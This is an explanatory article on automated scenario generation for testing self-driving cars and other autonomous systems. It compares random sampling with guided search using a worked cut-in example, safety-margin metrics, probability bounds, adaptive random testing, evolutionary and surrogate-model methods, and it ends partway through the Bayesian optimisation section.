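# Automated scenario generation for testing autonomous systems: guided search, random sampling and grouping failures by cause

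## Scenarios, safety margins and failures

In automated scenario generation, a program chooses the situations used to test self-driving cars, aircraft systems and robots. It might set how closely another car pulls in ahead, or how low the sun stands. A simulator plays out the situation, a rule determines whether the machine handled it, and the program chooses another, often thousands of times. Random sampling draws every situation from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. Any method that uses earlier results to choose the next situation is guided search.

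Autonomous vehicles can be tested in a simulator, on a closed track or on public roads. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe scenario-based testing, mostly in simulators, as widely adopted. Testers use this approach because a mathematical proof of safety may be impossible for systems this complex, and trying an unfinished system in the real world may be dangerous, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests among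 the credible methods that the rules require.

### The parts of a test

The system under test is the driving, flying or robot software whose behaviour the scenarios test. In many cars, it is a chain of modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, perception turns the data into objects and events, planning chooses a path, and control operates the brakes, throttle and steering. Other cars have an end-to-end system that goes directly from sensor input to control. A tester can often treat either kind as a black box, setting up the situation and watching the behaviour without looking inside.

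A scenario is a description of a situation and how it unfolds, with some numbers left open for a program to vary. These numbers are its parameters: speeds, gaps, weather, time of day. Every complete choice of values is one point in the parameter space. A parameter can also shape an input over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a simulated car with seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds, with the values in between filled in by interpolation, so that each scenario is a point in a ten-dimensional space. (Usage varies. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call the input a test case and keep "scenario" for the sequence of states that results.)

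The simulator usually runs in a closed loop. It computes what the sensors would register, the software responds, the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. If the car brakes early, the rest of the run changes. Replaying a recorded drive is not closed-loop, because the software's decisions cannot change the recording.

The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. The simplest oracle fails any run with a collision, and others also fail runs with traffic violations. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it through without changing speed. The car passes, but nobody can tell whether it drove well or recklessly. An oracle can also be too strict and fail a system for crashes that no driver could have prevented. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane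 keeping, accordingly forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", rather than all collisions.

### A cut-in worked by hand

In a hypothetical test, a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Another vehicle travelling at 20 m/s pulls into its lane at a distance g ahead and holds its speed, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The car under test takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the two speeds match.

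The gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 m during the reaction. Braking then has to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s, which at 6 m/s² uses up another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m. The car needs 13.3 m in all, and its safety margin, the number that says how far the run stayed from a violation, is

margin = g − 13.3 m.

A gap of 20 m leaves a safety margin of 6.7 m. A gap of 12 m is 1.3 m too short, so the margin is −1.3 m and the car hits the vehicle ahead. A scenario fails when its margin is zero or below. If gaps can range from 10 to 60 m, every scenario with a gap from 10 to 13.3 m fails. This range is a failure region, which is a connected part of the parameter space in which every scenario fails.

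### From a verdict to a number

Suppose a program has tried gaps of 60 m and 20 m, and the oracle passes both. These verdicts give the program no reason to search near one value before the other. The margins, 46.7 m and 6.7 m, show that shortening the gap brought the run closer to a crash, so an even shorter gap is worth trying. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) explains this in terms of hill-climbing, which means moving step by step in whichever direction improves a score. Hill-climbing requires a real-valued score rather than just a pass/fail verdict.

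Scenarios with a safety margin near zero are also useful to engineers because they show differences in performance most clearly. Practitioners who judged published test methods for the review *From Research to Practice* (2026) valued scenarios at the edge of what a vehicle can manage, such as those where emergency braking might avert a collision but other actions would not.

Several quantities can serve as the margin, and they do not agree on everything. The run with a 20 m gap goes as follows.

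| Time after cut-in | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.00 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 15.00 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 1.0 s | 10.75 m | 7 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 1.5 s | 8.00 m | 4 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 6.75 m | 1 m/s | 6.8 s |
| 2.17 s | 6.67 m | 0 m/s | none |

**Minimum distance** is the smallest value the gap takes, here 6.67 m, which matches the margin from the formula. Stanford AI Lab, in its account of black-box safety validation, calls this measure miss distance, the point of closest approach between two aircraft or vehicles. Measured distance stops at zero once the vehicles touch, so it cannot distinguish a scrape from a heavy impact, whereas the formula's margin, g − 13.3, becomes more negative the further the gap falls short.

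**Time to collision** is the gap divided by the closing speed. Hayward introduced it in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, defines it as the time left before the test vehicle strikes its target if both keep their present speed. *AgentDrive* (2026) applies the formula only when the following car is faster than the one ahead, since otherwise the gap is not closing. The cut-in clause of UN Regulation 157, in Lexploria's copy, also refers to a time to collision computed from the relative speed of the two vehicles.

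In the table, time to collision reaches its lowest value, just under 1.5 s, shortly after the brakes come on, but the distance keeps shrinking for another second and a half. Because the two measures reach their lowest values at different moments, they may rank two runs differently.

A search needs one number for each run, so it has to combine the values from each instant. It is common to take the minimum, but Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, also list the mean, the sum and various quantiles, and they doubt that anyone can yet name a best choice for all purposes. Another option is to add up the time spent below a threshold. With a threshold of 2 s, the run above scores 1.5 s. This total distinguishes a brief close call from a long spell of tailgating, even when both have the same minimum.

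**Signal temporal logic** (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its robustness value extends a margin to any requirement STL can express. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the standard rules for calculating it. The score for a basic condition, such as "the gap is at least 5 m", is the amount by which the condition holds. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Always, between times a and b" takes the lowest score in that window, and "eventually" takes the highest. A run satisfies the requirement if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

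Take the requirement that the gap stay at least 5 m throughout the first 2 seconds. Written with G for "always", the formula and its robustness ρ are

G[0,2] (gap ≥ 5), ρ = the lowest value of gap(t) − 5 for t from 0 to 2.

At the five times listed within the window, the scores are 15, 10, 5.75, 3 and 1.75. The gap shrinks steadily, so the last score is the lowest and ρ = +1.75 m. If the requirement had been 7 m, ρ would have been −0.25 m and the run would have failed without a crash.

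Robustness measures compliance with the requirement as written, including its time limits. In one benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, a simulated car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three of the seven control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within that window and a robustness of +0.42. The run passes even though the car exceeds 120 moments later. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, a failure. Robustness is calculated with nested minimums and maximums, so it has kinks and may have several local minima. Programs that minimise it therefore mostly use methods that need no derivatives.

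### Where a margin misleads

A small gap at walking pace may be harmless. Suppose one car creeps towards a garage wall 1 m away at 1 m/s, while another drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 20 m away. The first car's gap is twenty times smaller, which makes it look worse on distance. Time to collision is 1 s for both, so it does not distinguish them. But after a reaction time of half a second, the first car has to brake at only 1 m/s², while the second has 10 m left and would have to brake at 20 m/s², far beyond what a road car can do.

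The required deceleration separates the two. For a follower closing on a vehicle that holds its speed, it is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. United Nations rules use the idea to define "imminent collision risk" as a situation in which braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. In the cut-in, a starting gap of 15 m leads to exactly that limit, because the gap has shrunk to 10 m when the brakes come on and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the follower must brake at 5 m/s².

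Time to collision also assumes that vehicles keep a constant speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that it can therefore underestimate the risk when they accelerate or brake. For example, two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m apart, have an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same half a second later, the follower hits the leader, because it needed a gap of 15 m to stop safely. At junctions, two paths may cross, but a simple prediction rarely puts both vehicles at the crossing point at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues note that time to collision is then infinite in many scenes. A search can't tell which of these scenes is closer to a collision if they all score the same. Westhofen and colleagues describe an alternative, the distance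 of closest encounter, which stays finite when the vehicles are predicted to miss each other.

None of these numbers measures how bad the crash would be. In the two-car example above, the impact speed is only 3 m/s. *CCFM* (2026) measures severity separately, as the relative speed at impact, and combines it with the collision rate into one score. Combining quantities can make the result depend on their units. For the requirement "gap at least 5 m and time to collision at least 1 s", the 20 m run has a robustness of about 0.5 over the first 2 seconds, set by the time condition. If the gap is expressed in kilometres, the same run scores 0.00175, set by the distance condition. The driving is the same, but the search will work on a different condition, so someone has to choose the scales deliberately.

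Every margin also depends on an assumption about other road users, which can matter more than everything else in the calculation. The 13.3 m in the cut-in example is based on the other vehicle holding 20 m/s. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe distance that allows for the leader braking to a halt, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 5 m/s² and a 5 m reserve, which comes to 61 m at the speeds in the example. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses the car's own full stopping distance at 6.5 m/s² plus 1.5 m, which comes to 71 m. Both papers use the distance for a different purpose, to judge whether the software could fairly have avoided a collision, but a fivefold difference for one manoeuvre is a good reason to check the assumptions behind any published margin.

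A subtler assumption is that a system that passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones, a property Li and colleagues call rationality. In the cut-in, for example, a car that copes with a 20 m gap should also cope with a safer gap of 30 m. They tested eight open autopilots, and most violated either this property or a related one, that a car which completes a manoeuvre should also complete it from any intermediate point. For such a system, a large margin in a hard scenario is weak evidence about an easier one, and failures may occur where the slope of the margin does not indicate them.

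### Low sun, and two ways to fail

The cut-in scenario needs one more parameter, the sun's elevation, which ranges from 0° to 90°. Below 9°, the camera and radar give conflicting readings of what is ahead, and the car takes 1.0 s to react instead of 0.5 s. The figures are invented, but Song and colleagues mention a real failure of this kind, a fatal accident in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a truck against a bright sky. With the slower reaction, the car needs 10 × 1.0 + 8.3 = 18.3 m, and the margin becomes g − 18.3.

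Suppose the gap and the sun's elevation are independent, with the gap uniformly distributed between 10 and 60 m and the elevation uniformly distributed over its range. No real road has this distribution, but it simplifies the calculation. About 7.7% of scenarios then fail, and they form three groups.

| Gap | Sun | Share of all scenarios | Margin | Would a higher sun prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
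| 10–13.3 m | 9° or above | 6.0% | −3.3 to 0 m | Does not apply |
| 13.3–18.3 m | below 9° | 1.0% | −5 to 0 m | Yes |
| 10–13.3 m | below 9° | 0.7% | −8.3 to −5 m | No |

A failure therefore occurs either when the gap is too short even for a prompt reaction, or when it is long enough for a prompt reaction but too short for the delayed one. On a map of gap against sun elevation, the failures form a single L-shaped region, with a long band at short gaps and a small extension to longer gaps where the sun is low. Counting failure regions would give one, even though this region contains two failure conditions.

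The margin is g − 8.3 − 10 × (reaction time), where g is the gap. A low sun lengthens the reaction time, which takes 5 m off the margin at every gap. The lowest margin, −8.3 m, therefore occurs under a low sun at the shortest gap, 10 m, and a search that only minimizes the margin will end there. An engineer can learn little about the sensors from runs at that gap, because the car still crashes when the sun is high, with a margin of −3.3 m. The recordings show a very short gap every time, and the engineer may look no further. The runs that expose the sensor disagreement by itself have gaps between 13.3 and 18.3 m and less negative margins. The engineer has to repeat them with only the sun changed to see what they have in common.

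The two parameters also differ in how they guide a search. The margin falls steadily as the gap shrinks. As the angle decreases, the margin stays constant from 90° down to 9°, then drops abruptly by 5 m. A program that tries 50° and then 20° gets the same margin both times, so it has no sign that the margin drops at smaller angles.

For real systems, this raises the questions of whether guided search finds more than random sampling in the same number of simulator runs, and whether many failures mean many causes. In the cut-in, 1,000 random draws would produce about 77 failures on average, about 10 of them from the strip where failures occur only because of the low sun. A guided search might return several hundred failures, nearly all from the corner, so whether it finds more depends on what the tester is counting. As for causes, Humeniuk and colleagues collected roughly 200 distinct failures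 for each of two driving controllers and sorted them by the sequence of events into about 12 groups. Because they grouped the failures by resemblance, the number of underlying faults could be smaller or larger than the number of groups.

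## What probability theory says about random and guided testing

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that a random draw fails with probability p. It passes with probability 1 − p, and if the draws are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole test. In the cut-in example, short-gap crashes fill 6.7% of the parameter space, and crashes that happen only when the sun is low fill 1%. The table also includes a much rarer failure.

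| Condition | p | Average tests to the first such failure | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 6.7% | 15 | 44 |
| Low sun only | 1% | 100 | 299 |
| Rare failure | 0.001% | 100,000 | 299,572 |

A tester who stops after 44 runs has very probably seen a short-gap crash but has only a 36% chance of having seen one that depends on the sun.

The value of p depends on the distribution as well as on the car. For the same car, widening the range of gaps from 10–60 m to 10–110 m halves the short-gap share to 3.3% and raises the number of tests needed from 44 to 89.

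### What a clean record shows

The same formula gives a bound when every test passes. If the true failure rate were p, a record of n passes would have had probability (1 − p)^n. Rates that make this probability less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the record, so the upper bound is the rate at which it equals 5%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and since ln 0.05 is −3.0, the bound is

p ≤ about 3/n.

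After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct bound over many uses. It is not the probability that this car fails less than 1% of the time, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

The bound holds only if the draws are independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. The software must also stay the same throughout, so a patch restarts the count, and the oracle must catch every failure. The assumption about the distribution is usually the weakest, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) proposed a theory that gives the number of tests needed for a stated probability of correctness without relying on an assumed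 distribution of use.

A guided search chooses tests based on earlier results, so 300 guided runs without a failure do not support the 1% bound. In the cut-in example, a badly designed search could drift towards long gaps, and a car that fails in 7.7% of scenarios could pass all 300 tests. The share of failures among guided tests is not a failure rate either, although importance sampling can estimate one by reweighting draws from a deliberately biased distribution.

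### When earlier results help

Guidance works best when failures lie in connected regions and the margin shrinks as tests get closer to them. With the sun high, runs of the cut-in at 60 m and 35 m have margins of 46.7 m and 21.7 m. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 13.3 m, so a third run at 13 m fails. Random sampling takes 15 runs on average to find a failure.

Few real margins are straight lines, but a cruder rule also works well here. After the runs at 60 m and 35 m, the program can keep halving the distance to the shortest allowed gap. It would try 22.5 m, 16.25 m and then 13.1 m, and this fifth run would fail. If the failing band were 100 times narrower, halving would take 12 runs to find a failure, while random sampling would take 1,500 on average.

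More parameters can widen the difference further. Suppose a crash happens only when each of five parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range. This is the rare failure in the table, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per random draw. If the margin falls as each parameter separately approaches its dangerous tenth, a guided search can find the tenths one at a time in about 25 runs. But if the margin stays flat until all five are in place, earlier runs provide almost no information about where to search next.

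In an extreme case, exactly one of N scenarios fails, each is equally likely to be the one that fails, and every passing test returns the same margin. After k different tests, the probability of having found the failure is then k/N, whatever method chooses the tests. Isolated failures in a large space are close to this case.

In the cut-in with low sun, the margin changes with the gap but not with the sun's elevation until the sun is down to 9°. A search can therefore use the margin to settle at a gap of 15 m, where the car only just passes, but it still has to find the low sun by chance. Each random elevation has a one-in-ten chance of being low enough, so the search needs 29 tests for 95% confidence, against 299 when both parameters are random. A search that only minimises the margin loses this benefit because it does not stop at 15 m.

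Guided search is also harder when failures lie in several separate regions. A program that follows the margin downhill ends at whichever low point its starting scenario leads to, and if the margin is misleading, that point may be only a near miss. Restarting from random points helps. If a fraction b of starting points leads to a given region, the chance of reaching it in r starts is 1 − (1 − b)^r, the same formula as before with b in place of p. When b and p are both small and each descent takes m runs, guided search beats random sampling roughly when b/m is larger than p.

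For example, suppose 2% of starting points lead to a region and each descent takes 10 runs. A 95% chance of reaching the region then takes 149 starts, or 1,490 runs. For the same chance, random sampling needs 2,995 runs if the region fills 0.1% of the space, about twice as many as the search, but only 299 if it fills 1%, about a fifth as many.

*From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in dense simulated traffic as clustered in separate regions. It reports that genetic algorithms, which breed new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones, often settle on a few clusters too early. On one map in the CARLA simulator, there are 2.5 × 10^15 ways just to place the tested car and five others at the start. Collisions are also too sparse to guide a search well, so Liang and colleagues score near misses by distance, heading and closing speed around the moment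 of closest approach. Searching on several margins at once adds another difficulty, because the set of best compromises between them, the Pareto front, generally gains dimensions as margins are added.

### When a better method is too slow

The comparison so far has counted runs, but choosing a test also takes time. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how long a better method can take over each test before random sampling becomes more efficient.

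Böhme and Paul divide a program's inputs into k classes. Within a class, either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing draws from the whole input space, so it may hit some classes repeatedly and others not at all. Each random test takes one unit of time. An idealised systematic method tests every class exactly once, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. The goal is to reach classes that together contain a share x of all inputs. They call x the degree of confidence.

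The derivation is short when all classes have the same size. The systematic method must test xk classes, which takes

systematic time = c·x·k.

Random testing misses a given class in n draws with probability (1 − 1/k)^n, which is close to e^(−n/k) when k is large. It has therefore reached a share 1 − e^(−n/k) on average. Setting this equal to x and solving for n gives

random time = k·ln(1/(1 − x)).

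The systematic method is faster only if its time is the smaller of the two. The k cancels, leaving

c < ln(1/(1 − x)) / x.

The limit is 1.39 for x = 50%, 2.56 for 90% and 4.65 for 99%. It is low at 50% because random testing produces few repeats early on.

If a simulator needs one minute per run and the space has 100 equal classes, random testing reaches 90 of them after about 229 runs, or 229 minutes. The systematic method needs 90 runs, so it breaks even at about 2.54 minutes per run (229/90). One of those minutes is simulation, so the method finishes first if it chooses each scenario in less than about 93 seconds.

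When the classes can be any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit on how many times as long as a random test a systematic test can take before it becomes less efficient on average. The limit is 1/(ex − ex²), where e is about 2.718 and x is the confidence level. At 90% confidence the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 ms, a systematic test that takes more than 41 ms is less efficient on average. The limit is loose, so systematic testing can be less efficient even below it. For 99% confidence the formula gives about 37, but in their simulations with four distributions of class sizes, the actual break-even ratio never exceeded 7.

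When the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, very small classes favor systematic over random testing. In one simulation, most of 1,000 classes each covered less than a millionth of the input space, and 20 classes contained errors. Random testing found fewer than 3 of those 20 in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could have taken up to 100 times as long per test and still found as many.

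The cut-in has the same imbalance on a small scale. Its scenarios fall into three classes: passes, crashes at a short gap, and crashes that need a low sun. The ideal method covers all three in three tests, while random sampling takes 102 on average, so the ideal method could take up to 34 times as long per test and still be no slower overall. But testing each class exactly once requires knowing in advance that the car behaves differently when the sun is below 9°, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

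Böhme and Paul acknowledge that realistic guided methods, unlike their ideal one, revisit some classes. For driving simulators, these repeats matter more than the time spent choosing tests. If choosing a test takes one second and running it takes a minute, c is only 1.02. In the example with 100 classes, a guided method would then tie with random testing at 90% even if six in ten of its tests hit classes it had already seen, but with more repeats it would do worse than random testing, however quickly it chose tests.

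Böhme and Paul's hybrid method starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once the expected time to find a new class at random exceeds the time one systematic test takes. If there are k classes of equal size and a systematic test takes c times as long as a random one, the switch comes after k(1 − 1/c) classes have been found. That is half the classes when c = 2 and about 2 of 100 when c = 1.02.

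Their systematic method has no information about which classes fail, so the analysis does not cover a search guided by a margin. They also exclude methods that look for only one failing test. Their reasoning about time still applies to guided search, because a method must be effective enough to justify the time it spends on each test.

### Spreading the tests apart

Adaptive random testing falls between random sampling and following a margin. It uses the positions of earlier tests but not how close they came to failing. In the basic version, the program draws a few random candidates, measures the distance from each to its nearest earlier test, and runs the one with the largest distance. If the system has already passed the cut-in test at gaps of 20 m and 50 m, and the candidates are 24 m, 37 m and 58 m, their distances are 4, 13 and 8 m, so the program runs the test at 37 m.

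The method relies on neighbouring scenarios behaving alike, which makes a scenario far from every pass more likely to fail than one beside a pass. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, cited earlier findings that the performance of some testing strategies depends on the geometry of the failing inputs as well as on the failure rate. Researchers distinguish three patterns, which *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with small programs. A wrong formula that applies only when two inputs both lie between 0 and 10 gives a compact block of failures. A slightly misplaced boundary in an "if" condition gives a strip, and an error that appears only when both inputs are divisible by 4 gives scattered points. The L-shaped failure region of the cut-in is a strip with a small block attached.

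Spreading tests out helps when failures form blocks or strips, but helps little when they are scattered points. Several of the older studies in the 2019 review, including a study of hypothetical missile control programs, found failures in contiguous regions. In experiments on 12 published numerical programs with seeded errors, adaptive random testing needed up to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists the favourable conditions as a low failure rate, few parameters, and a small number of compact failure regions.

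Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, called this success an "illusion of effectiveness". They ran nearly ten trillion test cases on 3,727 mutants, copies of programs with small deliberate errors. One mutant of a triangle-classification program failed on about 1.5 inputs in 100,000. Adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes on average to expose the error, while random testing took 10.3 milliseconds, according to Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of tests they used, so the adaptive method spent nearly all its extra time measuring distances.

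The cost grows with the square of the number of tests, because every new candidate needs comparing with every earlier test. Suppose the adaptive method halves the number of tests to the first failure, from 1/p to N = 1/(2p), and considers w candidates each time. It saves N runs but computes about w·N²/2 distances. It therefore pays only if

time per run > (w·N/2) × time per distance.

With 10 candidates and the triangle mutant's failure rate, N is about 33,000, and a run must take roughly 165,000 times as long as one distance calculation. Arcuri and Briand considered such a large ratio highly unlikely in practice.

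This is quite likely for a driving simulator, because if a distance takes a microsecond to compute, the run need only last longer than about 0.17 seconds. With one-minute runs, the distance calculations would cancel the saving only after about 12 million tests, or 23 years of simulation on one machine. The objection about computing time is therefore much weaker, but the objection about benefit remains. The triangle experiment showed no significant saving in tests, and Arcuri and Briand found only a slight improvement in the chance of detecting a failure with a small, fixed number of tests. Driving scenarios also tend to have many parameters, which makes spreading less effective.

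Meyer (2011), whose group had extended the method to object-oriented programs, replied to the criticism in *Testing insights*. He conceded that total time is what matters, and noted that his group's paper had reported that the method took 1.6 times longer than random testing to find the first fault. But he rejected conclusions based on seeded errors, because automatic changes such as replacing a plus with a minus need not resemble the logical mistakes that programmers make. His objection applies equally to the seeded-error experiments that favoured the method.

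Studies in this field still rarely measure total time. Of the 131 empirical studies that Huang and colleagues surveyed, 73% counted the tests needed to find a failure and about 8% measured the time. They advise replacing random testing only where choosing a test takes considerably less time than setting it up and running it.

To reduce computation, Biagiola and colleagues' version keeps a running count of short character sequences in all earlier inputs and picks the candidate that makes this count most varied. The computation grows in proportion to the number of tests, and a test run needs to take only about 10 times as long as one such calculation for the method to be worthwhile. On six web applications, the method reached on average four times as many unique coverage targets as random testing. These targets are functions of the application rather than faults, so the result is indirect evidence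 about finding failures.

Liang and colleagues test driving systems in two stages. They use adaptive random testing to choose well-separated starting layouts, then move these towards higher risk while keeping them apart. They report finding up to 27.68% more safety violations than baseline methods. This figure measures both stages together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from spreading out the layouts.

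### From proofs to simulators

Only testing can establish whether a real driving system's failures form regions and whether the margin shrinks as scenarios get closer to them. Much of the evidence for contiguous failures comes from ordinary programs with a few numerical inputs. A driving system that contains neural networks may behave less regularly. In Li and colleagues' tests, some autopilots passed a hard scenario and then failed an easier one, which is a reason to expect some irregularity.

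Simulators may also give different results for the same scenario, for example when software timing varies. The random-sampling formula still holds if p is the average chance that a draw fails and the runs are independent. Böhme and Paul's analysis applies only if an input that fails once fails every time. If one class of scenarios crashes in only half its runs, a method that tests each class once has an even chance of missing it.

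Their classes are also hard to identify in a simulator. Failures that look alike may have different causes, so neither k nor the number of classes already reached is directly observable. Good–Turing estimates infer what remains unseen from the number of causes that have appeared exactly once, so someone must still decide which failures share a cause.

The comparison also depends on numbers that a proof cannot supply. In the example with separated regions, the same search won or lost depending on whether the region filled 0.1% or 1% of the space, and a tester does not know that figure beforehand. To measure the advantage, a tester must run both methods repeatedly on the same system, with the same total time and the same rule for counting distinct failures.

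## How guided search generates scenarios

Guided methods differ in what they carry over from one run to the next. Some keep the most dangerous scenarios found so far, some use a model fitted to predict the safety margin, and some learn a policy for disturbing the system. What a method carries over largely determines which failures it finds.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of scenarios and breeds new ones from the best. The tester first encodes each scenario as a list of values. For the cut-in, the list contains only the gap and the sun's elevation. The program simulates an initial population, scores each scenario by its margin, and selects those with the lowest margins as parents. Crossover builds a child from the values of two parents, and mutation then changes the child at random. The program simulates the children, and the cycle repeats.

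The search below starts from six random cut-ins and keeps the three with the lowest margins after each round. Each child takes its gap from one parent and its sun value from another, and then the search mutates one value.

| Run | Origin | Gap | Sun | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 52 m | 70° | 38.7 m |
| 2 | Random | 47 m | 15° | 33.7 m |
| 3 | Random | 35 m | 6° | 16.7 m |
| 4 | Random | 33 m | 40° | 19.7 m |
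| 5 | Random | 28 m | 58° | 14.7 m |
| 6 | Random | 22 m | 81° | 8.7 m |
| 7 | Gap of 6, sun of 3, gap mutates by −4 m | 18 m | 6° | −0.3 m |
| 8 | Gap of 5, sun of 3, sun mutates by +2° | 28 m | 8° | 9.7 m |
| 9 | Gap of 3, sun of 6, gap mutates by −3 m | 32 m | 81° | 18.7 m |
| 10 | Gap of 7, sun of 6, gap mutates by −5 m | 13 m | 81° | −0.3 m |
| 11 | Gap of 6, sun of 8, gap mutates by −6 m | 16 m | 8° | −2.3 m |
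| 12 | Gap of 8, sun of 7, gap mutates by −8 m | 20 m | 6° | 1.7 m |

Runs 3, 5 and 6 survive the first round. Run 3 has a longer gap than run 4 but still beats it, because the low sun takes 5 m off run 3's margin. Run 7 combines run 3's low sun with run 6's short gap and is the first to crash. After two generations, all three survivors (runs 7, 10 and 11) crash. Their average gap is under 16 m, compared with 36 m in the initial population, and two of them have a low sun. These mutations are hand-picked to keep the example short, so the example can't show how fast the search is.

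If the search continues, run 10 and its descendants will die out, and the population will cluster where the margins are lowest, at the shortest gaps and a low sun. The low sun also entered this population by luck, since six random scenarios include at least one with the sun below 9° only 47% of the time. Without one, crossover has no low sun to pass on, and only a chance mutation can introduce it.

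A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each run and an encoding in which a mixture of two parents makes sense, so it can handle discrete choices as well as numbers. It returns a population, and the tester can also log every failure found along the way. Real encodings are much longer than two values. For one of their baselines, Liang and colleagues reimplemented MOSAT, an earlier evolutionary tester, and gave each surrounding road user a sequence of ten actions. A vehicle has seven possible actions, such as braking or accelerating into the left lane, which makes about 282 million sequences for one vehicle. They attribute the clustering of genetic algorithms' results to inheritance, which passes each local minimum on to later generations.

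The score can measure the size of the set of safe solutions open to the vehicle instead of a distance. Klischat and Althoff's *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* uses a search that shrinks this set. In the cut-in with a prompt reaction, any braking between 3.3 and 6 m/s² avoids the crash at a gap of 20 m, but only full braking does at 13.3 m. A score like this measures how hard the situation is, so a scenario may count as critical even when the software handles it well.

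### Several scores at once

A second objective can keep the search from abandoning crashes that depend on the sun. Suppose the tester wants low margins and long gaps, since a crash at a long gap is more surprising. One scenario Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Run 7 dominates run 10, because both have a margin of −0.3 m and run 7 has the longer gap. Neither run 7 nor run 11 dominates the other, because run 11 has the lower margin but run 7 has the longer gap.

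NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for several objectives, sorts the population by dominance. The first front contains the scenarios that no other scenario dominates, and the second contains those dominated only by members of the first. The algorithm fills the next population front by front. If a front is too big for the remaining places, the algorithm favours scenarios with few close neighbours, as measured by crowding distance. To calculate a scenario's crowding distance, it divides the distance between the neighbours on either side by the range for each objective, then adds up the results. It always keeps the scenarios at the two ends of the front.

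This rule can discard failures that a tester wants to keep. Suppose NSGA-II has to pick six survivors from the twelve runs above. Eight of the twelve are on the first front, including the pass at 52 m, since no other run has a longer gap. The crowding rule then drops runs 7 and 12 because they have close neighbours, even though run 7 is one of only two crashes on the front. It keeps uneventful passes at 47 m and 52 m. A tester can guard against this by storing every failing run in an archive outside the population.

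Guided search depends on the choice of objectives. In the NSGA-II baselines that Liang and colleagues built, one objective recorded only whether the run broke a safety rule, and the other was the average distance from the rest of the generation. Neither measured how close a run came to failing.

### Surrogate models and boundaries

A run in a detailed simulator may take minutes, while a fitted formula can predict its result almost instantly. A surrogate method runs a few scattered scenarios and fits a model that predicts the margin everywhere else. It then uses the model to choose the next scenario, runs it and refits the model. In Bayesian optimisation, the model also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. This model is commonly a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the tested points.

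The program then has to choose between scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios it knows little about. One common rule picks the lowest value of

predicted margin − κ × standard deviation,

where a larger κ favours the unknown. Suppose the program has tested the cut-in only with the sun above 20°. For a gap of 16 m at 50° it predicts a margin of 2.7 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For 20 m at 5°, far from any test, it predicts 6.7 m with a standard deviation of 4 m. With κ = 1 the values are 2.2 and 2.7, and the program runs the first scenario, which returns exactly the margin it predicted. With κ = 2 they are 1.7 and −1.3, and it runs the second. The margin there is only 1.7 m, 5 m below the prediction, so the refitted model has its first evidence that a low sun matters.

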